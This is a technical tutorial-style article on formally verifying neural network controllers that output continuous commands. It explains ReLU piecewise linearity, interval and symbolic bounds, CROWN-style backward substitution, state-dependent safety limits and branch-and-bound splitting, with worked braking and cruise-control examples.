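# Formal verification of neural network controllers with continuous actions

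## Neural controllers, safe action bounds and what counts as a proof

A neural controller is a neural network that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for it. The measurements form the state, a list of $n$ numbers such as positions and speeds. The commands form the action, a list of $m$ numbers such as a force, a steering angle or an acceleration. The controller is therefore a function $f: \mathbb{R}^n \to \mathbb{R}^m$, which the device evaluates repeatedly while it runs. In reinforcement learning, which trains such networks by trial and error against a reward, this function is usually called a "policy". Formally verifying a neural controller means proving, from the network's weights, that its commands stay inside a set of allowed actions for every state in some region, including states that nobody tested.

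These networks are small compared with language models. The cruise controller in *NNV* (2020), a paper on the verification tool of that name, has five layers of 20 neurons and issues a new acceleration command every 0.1 s. The number of inputs varies more. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A controller that receives the aircraft's sideways position and heading error has two inputs, while one that receives a small camera image has 128.

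### Why ReLU networks are piecewise linear

Each layer of a network multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies an activation function to every entry: $z_i = \sigma(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i)$. The most common activation in this field is the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

A ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise linear function. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1) + 3$. Below $x = 1/2$ the neuron outputs zero, so the function is 3. Above $x = 1/2$ the function is $2x + 2$. Adding neurons can add more pieces, but each piece is still linear, because once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed, each layer is a linear map plus a constant, and so is the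 whole network. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016) proved the converse in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, showing that every continuous piecewise linear function can be represented by some ReLU network.

Finding the largest output on any single piece means solving a linear program, which computers do easily, but there can be a huge number of pieces. A network with $k$ neurons has at most $2^k$ of them, as *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) notes, which is about $10^{30}$ for the cruise controller's 100 neurons. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that the typical count stays far below the maximum, both before and during training. But a count far below $10^{30}$ can still be very large, and a proof has to account for every piece that touches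 the region of interest.

### The property, and why a grid of tests does not establish it

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard form of what one wants to prove:

$$x \in \mathcal{X} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}.$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is a set of states and $\mathcal{Y}$ a set of allowed actions. For example, a car's controller might receive the distance $d$ to an obstacle and the speed $v$, and output an acceleration, which is negative for braking. A reasonable requirement is that the commanded acceleration be at most −3 m/s² whenever the distance is under 20 m and the speed is over 10 m/s. If the top speed is 30 m/s, $\mathcal{X}$ is the box $0 \le d \le 20$, $10 \le v \le 30$ (a set with one interval per input), and $\mathcal{Y}$ is all numbers up to −3. The property holds exactly when the maximum of $f$ over the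 box is at most −3, so a single state with a weaker braking command violates it.

(Anyone who goes on to the literature should check the conventions. Katz, Corso and colleagues let $\mathcal{Y}$ stand for the actions to avoid, and other works do the same. "SAT" means in some papers that the property holds and in others that the solver has found a violation.)

The obvious way to check the braking rule is to try it. Take every distance from 0 to 20 m in steps of 0.2 m, and every speed from 10 to 30 m/s in steps of 0.2 m/s. That makes 101 × 101 = 10,201 states. Say the command is −4 m/s² at all of them. The following network, with three neurons, fits those results perfectly:

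$$f(d, v) = -4 + 100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d - 10.05) - 200\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d - 10.10) + 100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d - 10.15).$$

All three ReLU terms are zero at distances up to 10.05 m from the obstacle, and they cancel from 10.15 m on. Between those distances, the command rises to +1 m/s², so the car speeds up at 10.1 m. The nearest tested distances are 10.0 m and 10.2 m, so the tests miss this acceleration and all pass.

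This network is contrived, and random testing would find the fault. The command breaks the rule on 0.4% of the region (its violation rate), so 10,201 random states would include about 41 bad ones. But random tests would most likely miss a spike a thousand times narrower, with correspondingly larger weights. Testing alone doesn't limit how much the output can change between tested states. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) computes guaranteed output bounds using such a limit, the Lipschitz constant $L$. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, and the grid spacing is $h$, then the true maximum exceeds the largest tested value by at most $Lh/2$. For the network above, $L$ is 100, so a spacing of 0.2 allows an excess of 10 m/s², which is too loose to be useful. Reducing the excess to 1 m/s² requires a spacing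 of 0.02 and a grid of about a million states. With five inputs and the same number of values for each, the grid would have about $10^{15}$ states.

The same worry arose over ACAS Xu, a real collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, a prototype of which uses neural networks. Earlier certification work had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, judged these insufficient to show that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour.

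A partial approach is to prove the property on a small box around each of several hand-picked states. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, criticise this approach for its low coverage. The proof is valid inside each box, but a hundred boxes, each 0.2 m by 0.2 m/s, cover one per cent of the braking region.

### What a verifier's answer is worth

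A verifier is sound if it never reports "safe" when a violation exists, and complete if it always settles the question given enough time. Liu and colleagues treat termination, meaning that the program always stops, as a separate requirement.

Many verifiers give up completeness for speed. Suppose the braking controller's true maximum over the box is −3.6, the rule sets a limit of −3.0, and a fast method computes an upper bound of −2.9. The bound is correct but too loose to prove the rule. A sound verifier then has to return "unknown", one of the three answers (with "verified" and "falsified") that the tool of Li and colleagues can give. An "unknown" is not evidence of a fault. How loose a bound can be and still prove the rule depends on the margin, the distance between the network's true extreme output and the limit it must respect. Here the margin is 0.6, and the bound overshot the true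 maximum by 0.7.

When the property fails, a complete verifier produces a counterexample, a state (say 18 m and 12 m/s) at which the command is −2.4. Anyone can confirm it by evaluating the network once. A single evaluation can't confirm the answer "verified", so one must either trust the verifier or have it write out a proof that a separate program can check. Katz, Barrett and colleagues planned to add this feature to their own solver.

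The method in *Reluplex* is complete, but the problem it solves is NP-complete, so it isn't expected to be fast in the worst case. In experiments on 45 ACAS Xu networks, the solver proved one property for 41 of them in about 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on the other four. A second property was false for 35 networks. The paper explains that their behaviour was acceptable, and that the property had not allowed for the networks' bias towards repeating their previous advice. A counterexample therefore shows that a network violates the property, but the property may need correcting rather than the network.

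### What changes when actions are continuous

ACAS Xu chooses among five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, and a weak or strong turn to either side. Each network outputs one score per piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. To prove that the system never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead, the verifier looks for a state with an intruder straight ahead where the "clear of conflict" score is lower than the other four. This condition consists of four inequalities between outputs, so it depends only on the order of the scores.

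With continuous actions, the network outputs the command itself instead of scores to be compared. Verification therefore requires, as Katz, Corso and colleagues put it, the minimum and maximum control output over a region of states. For $m$ outputs, that means solving $2m$ optimisation problems, which give a range for each output. These ranges are enough if the allowed set is itself a box. If the allowed set ties the outputs together, for instance by permitting less acceleration in a sharper turn, the ranges may not be enough, because they can include a forbidden combination that the network never produces. One can address this by treating the relevant combination of outputs, say acceleration plus twice the steering angle, as an additional output and bounding that.

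Yes/no questions can be used to estimate a range. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) defines the range problem as computing the supremum and infimum of an output over a set of inputs, and notes that it can be expressed as a verification problem. One such yes/no question is "Is there a state in the box with a command above −3?" If the maximum is known to lie in some interval, asking whether any command exceeds the midpoint halves the interval, and ten such questions shrink it about a thousandfold.

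*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares the running times of current tools on policies with discrete actions. Its ranking is only indirect evidence of how those tools would perform on ranges of continuous commands.

Reinforcement learning often trains a network that outputs a probability distribution over actions, commonly a Gaussian when the actions are continuous. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each state, from which the action is drawn at random. A Gaussian has tails in both directions, so a proof can bound the mean or the probability of a violation, but no finite bound holds for the drawn action with certainty. If the braking network outputs a mean of −3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about one command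 in six is weaker than −3.

Zangooei and colleagues state their properties for continuous actions on the mean of the action distribution. This loses nothing if actions were sampled only for exploration during training. They observe that deployed agents in computer systems and networks mostly run deterministically and take the most probable action, which for a Gaussian is the mean. If the device keeps sampling after deployment, however, the proof applies to the mean action, which the device almost never sends.

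### Constant and state-dependent bounds

One standard construction does keep even the sampled action within fixed limits. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) passes the Gaussian draw $z$ through the function tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and rescales the result to the range of the actuator. For a car that can do anything between −8 and +2 m/s², the midpoint is −3 and the half-range 5, so the command is

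$$a = -3 + 5\tanh z.$$

This satisfies the constant bound $-8 \le a \le 2$ in every state, whatever the weights are. Plain clipping has the same effect. To "prove" that such a controller respects its actuator limits is to prove something about the last layer and nothing about what the network has learned. (A network without such a layer does need a real proof, even for a constant bound.)

The braking rule is different because its limit depends on the state. The command must be at most −3 when the obstacle is near and the car is fast, and can be up to +2 otherwise. The tanh does not enforce the −3 limit. The command is at most −3 exactly when $z \le 0$, and whether $z \le 0$ throughout the box depends on every layer before the last. Narrowing the output range to −8 to −3 everywhere would satisfy the rule in all states, but the car would always brake. Zangooei and colleagues similarly note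 that a network with a constant output may satisfy their own properties trivially.

So most of the difficulty sits in the state-dependent case, and that is also where the useful bounds are. *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (2020), whose approach is to build the limit into the output layer, considers a cruise controller that may demand only so much acceleration that the car can still brake later, without excessive deceleration or jerk and without getting too close to the vehicle ahead. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) writes such a limit out. The main part of it is

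$$2B\left(p + Tv + \tfrac{1}{2}T^2 a\right) > (v + Ta)^2,$$

where $p$ is the gap to the car ahead, $v$ the relative speed, $a$ the relative acceleration that the controller chooses, $T$ the longest time between two decisions and $B$ the strongest available braking. The bracket on the left is the gap after one period; the right-hand side is the square of the relative speed by then. Since braking from speed $s$ takes a distance of $s^2/2B$, the inequality requires the remaining gap to exceed the remaining braking distance.

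A fixed $\mathcal{Y}$ cannot express a limit that depends on the state. If the limit takes only a few values, as in the braking rule, one can split the region into parts and verify each against its own constant bound. If the limit varies continuously, one can include it in the function being verified. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe checks whether $F(x) > 0$ throughout a box, where $F$ can combine the network with any other operations the verifier supports. For an upper limit $h(x)$ on a single command, one can use $F(x) = h(x) - f(x)$. The verifier must then bound the nonlinear limit as well as the network.

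### One decision and a whole trajectory

Everything so far concerns one evaluation of the network. A controller in use forms a closed loop with the physical system: each action changes the next state, which the controller then receives. If $G$ is a model of the system, the loop is $x_{t+1} = G(x_t, f(x_t))$. Its reachable set contains all the states at which it can arrive from a given set of starting states. (Some authors also speak of the "output reachable set", which is merely the set of actions $f(\mathcal{X})$.)

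A proof about single decisions does not in general give a proof about trajectories, as the braking rule shows. Suppose the car is 20 m from a stationary obstacle, travelling at 20 m/s, and the controller commands exactly −3 m/s² at every step. Each decision complies with the rule, but the car needs $20^2/(2 \cdot 3) \approx 67$ m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s. The proof is valid, but the property it establishes is too weak to rule out a collision.

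A trajectory property takes more to specify. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines the problem by, among other things, a set of initial states, a model of the dynamics, the admissible perturbations, a time step, a number of steps, and the unsafe states at each step. In a widely used benchmark, a car on cruise control follows another car that slows down, and the gap must remain at least 10 m plus 1.4 times the follower's speed. *OVERT* (2021) requires this at steps 1 to 55. In the *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) version, the follower starts at least 79 m behind, with a required gap of about 52 m, and the property covers 50 steps of 0.1 s, so a proof applies only to the first five seconds of driving.

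Most work verifies single decisions rather than trajectories. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) reports the same of neural network verification in general, and only one of the formal methods in the table of Marzari and colleagues reasons over several steps. The table is a little rough, but the imbalance it shows is real. For example, it lists version 2.0 of NNV under single decisions, although the 2020 NNV paper computes how the gap between two cars evolves over time. Trajectories are harder to verify because the approximation error at each step carries into the next. Counterexamples are also larger, since one may be an entire run of the system instead of a single state.

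Trajectory proofs build on the single-decision result. Katz, Corso and colleagues divide the state space into boxes, compute the range of actions that the network can output in each, and use the dynamics to list every box that the system could enter next. If no chain of boxes leads from the starting box to an unsafe one, the start is safe. If some chain does, the result is inconclusive, since the lists include moves that the real system may never make. The other route is to use a controller envelope, a state-dependent action bound already proved to keep the system safe as long as the controller obeys it at every decision.

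## Bounding a network's output over one box of inputs

To prove that a command is at most −3 throughout a box, a verifier needs an upper bound on the command that is at most −3. Several methods compute an upper bound without dividing the box. They differ mainly in how much they record about how each neuron's value depends on the inputs.

### Interval propagation

The simplest method computes an interval for every neuron, starting from the inputs. Suppose the values $z$ entering a layer lie between $l$ and $u$, with one lower and one upper limit per entry, and the layer computes $Wz + b$. A positive weight contributes most when its input is at the upper limit, and a negative weight when its input is at the lower limit. So let $W^+$ contain the positive weights, with zeros elsewhere, and $W^-$ the negative ones. Then

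$$W^+ l + W^- u + b \;\le\; Wz + b \;\le\; W^+ u + W^- l + b.$$

For example, if $z_1$ is between 0 and 1 and $z_2$ is between 1 and 2, then $2z_1 - 3z_2 + 1$ lies between $0 - 6 + 1 = -5$ and $2 - 3 + 1 = 0$. The ReLU function never decreases, so it maps the interval $[l, u]$ to $[\max(0, l), \max(0, u)]$.

Repeating these two steps for each layer gives an interval for the output. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, prove that it always contains the true range. (A program also has to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, as their tool ReluVal does. Otherwise rounding errors could cut off part of the range.)

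The interval can be much wider than the true range, though. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) give a toy policy network with two inputs between 0 and 1, for which interval propagation yields an output between −5 and 9. This proves that the output is at most 10, but not whether it always stays below 5, since the network may never produce the values from 5 to 9.

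### The dependency problem

Interval propagation treats the neurons in a layer as if each could reach its extreme value independently, even though they share inputs. The smallest example from Wang and colleagues is a network that computes $2x - x$ with two neurons. The output equals $x$, so it stays between 0 and 1 when $x$ does, but interval arithmetic gives $[0, 2] - [0, 1] = [-1, 2]$. This overestimation is called the dependency problem.

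The second example is a small steering network whose inputs are the distance $x$ to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach $y$, between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes $2x + 3y$, which ranges from 11 to 27, and another computes $x + y$, which ranges from 5 to 11. The output, the steering angle, is the first minus the second. Plain intervals bound it between 0 and 22, which doesn't prove that it stays below 20 as required. Reaching 22 would require $x = 6$ and $y = 5$ in the first neuron but $x = 4$ and $y = 1$ in the second. The output simplifies to $x + 2y$, which never exceeds 16.

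Interval bounds become far looser when large weights cancel. The braking controller with the hidden spike adds three ReLUs, weighted 100, −200 and 100, to a constant of −4, and its command never exceeds +1 m/s². For distances from 0 to 20 m, the ReLUs have a minimum of 0 and maxima of 9.95, 9.90 and 9.85, so interval propagation gives an upper bound of $-4 + 995 + 985 = 1976$ and a lower bound of $-4 - 1980 = -1984$.

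Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, use an even simpler network that is convenient for comparing methods. It computes the larger of two inputs, each between 0 and 1, as

$$\max(x, y) = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x).$$

For $x$ and $y$ in $[0, 1]$, the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)$, which equals the larger of $x$ and $y$, so its true output range is $[0, 1]$. The first hidden neuron outputs $x$, because $x$ is never negative, and its interval is $[0, 1]$. The input to the second neuron, $y - x$, lies in $[0, 1] - [0, 1] = [-1, 1]$, so its output interval after the ReLU is also $[0, 1]$. Adding the two output intervals gives $[0, 2]$. An output of 2 would require $x = 1$ and $y - x = 1$, hence $y = 2$, which is outside the box.

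### From symbolic intervals to sloping lines

ReluVal addresses this problem with symbolic intervals. For each neuron, it stores lower and upper bounds as linear expressions in the network's inputs, and it converts them to numbers as late as possible. In the steering network, both hidden neurons are positive throughout the box, so their ReLUs leave the expressions unchanged. Subtracting one expression from the other gives $x + 2y$, which yields the true output range, 6 to 16.

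ReluVal loses precision at an ambiguous neuron, one whose input may be positive or negative within the box. No single linear expression describes such a neuron's output, so ReluVal bounds it with constants, 0 below and the largest possible value above. In the max network, the second neuron is ambiguous because its input is $y - x$, and ReluVal bounds its output by 0 and 1. The network's output then lies between $x$ and $x + 1$, which gives $[0, 2]$ again. The bound is no tighter because ReluVal keeps the linear expression for the first neuron but drops it for the second, where it was needed.

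*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced the successor tool, Neurify, which replaces the constants with sloping lines. If the neuron's input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\frac{u}{u - l}\,z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u - l}\,(z - l).$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval, the points $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The graph bends upwards, so it stays below that line. The lower line is parallel to the upper one and passes through the origin. A pair of lines that encloses a nonlinear function in this way is called a linear relaxation.

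For the second neuron of the max network, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so the slope is $1/2$:

$$\tfrac12 (y - x) \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x) \;\le\; \tfrac12 (y - x + 1).$$

Adding the first neuron, which is exactly $x$, gives

$$\tfrac12 (x + y) \;\le\; \text{output} \;\le\; \tfrac12 (x + y + 1).$$

The left side is smallest at $x = y = 0$, where it is 0. The right side is largest at $x = y = 1$, where it is 1.5. The bounds are therefore $[0, 1.5]$, which is better than $[0, 2]$ but still not $[0, 1]$. (Hjort and Rezine credit this result to both ReluVal and Neurify, but ReluVal's published algorithm uses the constants and gives 2.)

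The remaining 0.5 comes from the corner $x = y = 1$, where $y - x = 0$. There the ReLU outputs 0 and the upper line is at 0.5, which is the largest gap between them. In general the largest gap is $-lu/(u - l)$, whereas a constant upper bound can be off by $u$. No other upper line would be tighter, because any line at or above the ReLU at both ends of the interval is also at or above this one everywhere in between. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) therefore calls the upper line optimal.

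Sloping lines sometimes give looser bounds than plain intervals. For a single ReLU with an input between −1 and 1, Neurify's lower line falls to −0.5, while plain intervals give the exact minimum of 0. Both bounds are valid, so a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter one. Hjort and Rezine's procedure similarly keeps the tightest bound found so far on each neuron's input.

### Backward substitution

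Neurify works forwards, carrying a lower and an upper expression from each layer to the next, but it still loses some of the dependency between neurons. Let $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)$ and suppose that two neurons in the second layer both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(r + 1)$, and that the output is their difference, which is always 0. The forward method subtracts one neuron's lower expression from the other's upper expression and gets an upper bound of 0.5. A backward method starts at the output and first collects the coefficients of $r$, which are $+1$ and $-1$. These cancel before the lines for $r$ are substituted, so the bound is 0.

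CROWN, the method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, works backwards. To find a lower bound on an output, start from the last layer, which already expresses the output as a linear function of the final ReLU values. Then replace each ReLU with a line. If its coefficient is positive, use the lower line, because a smaller ReLU value makes the output smaller. If the coefficient is negative, use the upper line. The output now has a lower bound that is linear in the inputs to those ReLUs. Each of these is in turn a linear function of the previous layer's values, so substitute it and collect terms. Repeating this for every layer ends with

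$$f(x) \;\ge\; a^\top x + b \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the box.}$$

The minimum of a linear function over a box needs no search. Each input contributes separately, so one sets $x_i$ to its lower limit $l_i$ where $a_i$ is positive and to its upper limit $u_i$ where $a_i$ is negative:

$$\min_{l \le x \le u} \left(a^\top x + b\right) = \sum_{a_i > 0} a_i l_i + \sum_{a_i < 0} a_i u_i + b.$$

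The minimum of $2x - 3y + 1$ on the unit square is −2, at $x = 0$ and $y = 1$. An upper bound is computed the same way, but with upper and lower swapped for both the lines and the limits.

Computing the lines requires $l$ and $u$ for every ambiguous neuron. Plain intervals can provide these limits, but they tend to be loose, which makes the lines loose too. Wang and colleagues attribute the large overestimates of an earlier method by Ehlers to this problem. Li and colleagues describe getting tighter limits by treating each hidden neuron as if it were the output and running the backward substitution for it too. This starts at the first layer, where the limits follow directly from the box, and continues layer by layer.

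Other activations only need their own bounding lines. The function tanh bends upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. On an interval where it only bends downwards, Zhang and colleagues use a tangent as the upper line and the line joining the endpoints as the lower one. Where it only bends upwards, they do the reverse. If the interval includes zero, they usually choose a tangent that passes through an endpoint and find where it touches the curve by bisection. A tanh at the end of a controller is simpler to handle because the function is increasing, so applying it to the bounds on its input gives the bounds on the command.

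### Adjustable slopes

The upper line for an ambiguous ReLU is fixed, but the lower line can be any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, since such a line never rises above the ReLU. It matches the ReLU exactly on negative inputs when $\alpha = 0$ and on positive inputs when $\alpha = 1$. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 if $u \ge |l|$ and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. According to the *Primer*, this choice makes CROWN equivalent to DeepPoly, another well-known method.

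Minimizing the area doesn't always give the best bound on the output, because the area doesn't depend on the rest of the network. For example, the output $0.3z - \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, where $z = x - y$ again lies between −1 and 1, is never positive. The ReLU has a negative coefficient, so an upper bound uses the lower line $\alpha z$ and gives $(0.3 - \alpha)z$, which is at most $|0.3 - \alpha|$. The area rule sets $\alpha = 1$, which gives a bound of 0.7. Neurify's slope of 0.5 gives 0.2, and a slope of 0.3 gives 0, the true maximum.

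Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, turned this observation into the method now called α-CROWN. It gives each ambiguous neuron its own $\alpha$ and adjusts them all by gradient steps, much as one trains a network, to tighten the final bound. Every setting of the slopes gives a valid bound, so the program can stop at any time. For a lower bound, the problem is

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \; \min_{x \in \text{box}} \; L(x, \alpha),$$

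where $L$ is the linear function from the backward substitution. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) states it in this order. The equation that Xu and colleagues print has a minimum over $\alpha$ instead, which would select the loosest bound and is evidently a slip.

An alternative to tuning the slopes is to solve a linear program that keeps both lower lines, $0$ and $z$, together with the upper line, so that the relaxation is a triangle. Xu and colleagues explain that the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program if both methods use the same limits $l$ and $u$ for the hidden neurons. Tuning can also give a tighter bound, because adjusting the slopes tightens those limits, which are fixed in the linear program.

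Neither method improves the upper bound of 1.5 for the max network, because that bound depends only on the upper line. The upper bounds are much looser for the braking controller with the spike, whose true maximum is 1. The area rule sets $\alpha = 0$ for the middle neuron and gives an upper bound of 1976, no better than plain intervals. The best slope, 0.495, lowers it to about 996.

### Limits that depend on the state

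A state-dependent limit involves both the state and the command, so the quantity to bound is some function $g(x, f(x))$. Bounding the limit and the network separately and then comparing the results brings back the dependency problem. Suppose the command is $\max(x, y)$ on the unit square and must stay below $x + y + 0.6$. It does so everywhere on the square, but the limit ranges from 0.6 to 2.6 and the command from 0 to 1. These ranges are exact, yet they overlap, so comparing them can't prove that the rule holds.

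Treating limit and network as one function avoids this. The limit minus the command is

$$x + y + 0.6 - x - \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x) = y + 0.6 - \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x).$$

Replacing the ReLU with its upper line $\tfrac12(y - x + 1)$ leaves $\tfrac12(x + y) + 0.1$, which is at least 0.1. This proves the rule, even though the same line is too loose to give the network's exact range.

Li and colleagues call such a combined function a computation graph, meaning a network of elementary operations such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs. Backward substitution works on any graph for which each operation has a linear relaxation. For a product $pq$, the lines come from a simple inequality. Since $p - l_p$ and $q - l_q$ are never negative, neither is their product, and multiplying out gives

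$$pq \;\ge\; l_q\,p + l_p\,q - l_p l_q.$$

The other limits give three similar inequalities, one more lower bound and two upper bounds. For a square, both upper bounds become $s^2 \le (l + u)s - lu$.

One example is the cruise-control limit $2B(p + Tv + \tfrac12 T^2 a) > (v + Ta)^2$, where the network's output $a = f(p, v)$ appears on both sides and is squared on the right. Suppose the strongest braking $B$ is 8 m/s², the decision period $T$ is 0.1 s, and the relative speed after one period, $s = v + Ta$, lies between 9 and 10 m/s. Then $s^2 \le 19s - 90$. Replacing $s^2$ with this bound makes the left side minus the right side linear in $a$, with coefficient $BT^2 - 19T = 0.08 - 1.9 = -1.82$. The coefficient is negative, so the proof needs only an upper bound on the acceleration. Bounding the two sides separately would have combined the lowest acceleration on the left with the highest on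 the right. Replacing the square adds little error here, since $19s - 90$ exceeds $s^2$ by at most 0.25. If $s$ could be anything from 0 to 10 m/s, the excess would reach 25.

Rules of the form "if the state is in this region, then the command must be at most −3" can be checked the same way. "If A then B" is true whenever A is false or B is true, so Li and colleagues bound one expression for each possibility, and the box passes if at least one of the expressions is positive throughout the box. This lets the verifier handle a region that isn't a box, such as all states within a certain distance of a target, by working on a box that surrounds it.

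Some limits apply to a combination of commands, such as acceleration plus twice the steering angle. To bound this sum, one starts the backward substitution with the coefficients 1 and 2, which takes no more computation than bounding a single output. Zhang and colleagues recommend the equivalent step for classifiers, where one bounds the difference between two scores.

### Zonotopes and Taylor models

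Two other representations address the dependency problem by carrying more than an interval through the network. A zonotope writes every value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Here $x = 0.5 + 0.5e_1$ and $y = 0.5 + 0.5e_2$, so $y - x = 0.5e_2 - 0.5e_1$ contains the same $e_1$ as $x$. Adding the two expressions cancels $e_1$, which is impossible with intervals. An ambiguous ReLU adds a new unknown to cover the gap between the two parallel lines that bound it. The max network's output bound is again $[0, 1.5]$.

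A Taylor model represents a value as a polynomial in the inputs plus an interval that bounds the remaining error. The polynomial can include squares and products of the inputs, which a zonotope can only approximate linearly. This helps more with the smooth equations of a physical system than with a ReLU, because a low-degree polynomial approximates the ReLU's corner poorly.

### Cost and tightness

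Interval propagation takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice, which is on the order of $mn^2$ operations for $m$ layers of $n$ neurons. Zhang and colleagues give $m^2 n^3$ for CROWN, mainly because it runs a backward substitution for every hidden neuron as well as for the outputs. For a controller with five layers of 20 neurons, that is 2,000 operations for interval propagation and 200,000 for CROWN, and a modern computer can do either in well under a second. α-CROWN repeats the substitution for each gradient step, and Li and colleagues compare the running time of one substitution to that of a gradient computation in training.

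How much the extra computation tightens the bounds depends on the network. Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal's symbolic intervals reduce the error of plain interval bounds by 85.67%, and that Neurify's sloping lines reduce the error of symbolic intervals by a further 59.64% on average. These figures come from separate evaluations. If both applied to the same network, about 6% of the original error would remain.

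Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN on image classifiers, measuring how much an image can be altered while provably keeping its label. On networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN certified alterations 19 to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did, but took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. Fast-Lin is an earlier method whose upper and lower lines always have the same slope. Networks with tanh took 18 to 40% longer than ReLU networks of the same size. On their small networks, solving a linear program for every neuron was orders of magnitude slower. Xu and colleagues report that a complete verifier built on tuned slopes ran about 30 times faster than a basic one built on linear programs, although that figure also reflects the use of a graphics processor and includes the time spent on splitting. None of these networks is a controller, so the percentages may not carry over.

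For a controller, the margin determines whether a tighter method is worth the extra computation. If the output of the max network must stay below 2.5, plain intervals can prove it. If the limit is 1.6, plain intervals fail but the sloping lines succeed. If the limit is 1.2, the sloping lines, tuned slopes and the linear program all fail, and the verifier has to split the problem into smaller ones.

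## Splitting the input space until every box is decided

A bound that is too loose on a large box may be tight enough on each half of it. In the steering network of Wang and colleagues, the limit on the steering angle is 20, but plain interval arithmetic bounds the angle only between 0 and 22. Splitting the range of approach angles (1 to 5) at 3 tightens these bounds to 2 to 16 on one half and 6 to 20 on the other, so the steering angle never exceeds 20.

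### The algorithm

Suppose the command must be at most $c$ throughout a box. The verifier keeps a list of undecided boxes, which at first contains only the original one. It takes a box from the list and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound $\underline{f}$ and an upper bound $\overline{f}$ on the command over the box.
2. If $\overline{f} \le c$, accept the box.
3. Evaluate the network at a test point, usually the centre of the box. If the command there exceeds $c$, or if $\underline{f} > c$, report a violation.
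4. Otherwise, halve the box along one axis and put both halves on the list.

If the list empties before a violation is found, the property holds. This is the simplest form of branch and bound, a general method that splits a problem wherever the bounds don't settle it.

The braking controller with the hidden spike is a good test because a check of 10,201 grid points missed its fault. Its command must be at most −3 m/s² at distances from 0 to 20 m. Suppose the verifier uses ReluVal's symbolic intervals and always splits a box by halving its distance range. The box from 0 to 10 m passes at once, since all three ReLUs are zero there. The box from 10 to 20 m doesn't pass, so the verifier halves it. From 15 to 20 m all three ReLUs are positive, their expressions cancel, and the bound is exactly −4, so that box passes too. Each time the verifier halves the box that starts at 10 m, the far half passes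 in the same way and the near half remains. After seven halvings in total, the near half runs from 10 to 10.16 m. The command at its centre is −1.19 m/s², so the verifier has found a violation after bounding at most 15 boxes.

### Soundness and termination

The procedure is sound whenever the bounds are valid, regardless of which axis it chooses to split. The two halves of a box share the cut and together cover the box. So as long as the verifier has reported no violation, every state in the original region lies either in an accepted box or in a box still on the list. Once the list is empty, every state lies in an accepted box, where the command is at most $\overline{f}$ and therefore at most $c$.

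The verifier reports a violation only after evaluating the network at that input, so the violation is real if the evaluation is accurate. Wang and colleagues found that rounding errors had caused Reluplex to return counterexamples for two ACAS Xu networks that have none.

Termination requires the bounds to tighten as the boxes shrink. Wang and colleagues prove this for interval propagation: on a box whose longest side is $w$, the upper bound exceeds the true maximum by at most $Kw$, for some constant $K$ that depends on the network. Let $\gamma = c - \max f$ be the margin. If $\gamma$ is positive, every box with sides of at most $\gamma/K$ passes, because

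$$\overline{f} \;\le\; \max f + K \cdot \frac{\gamma}{K} \;=\; c.$$

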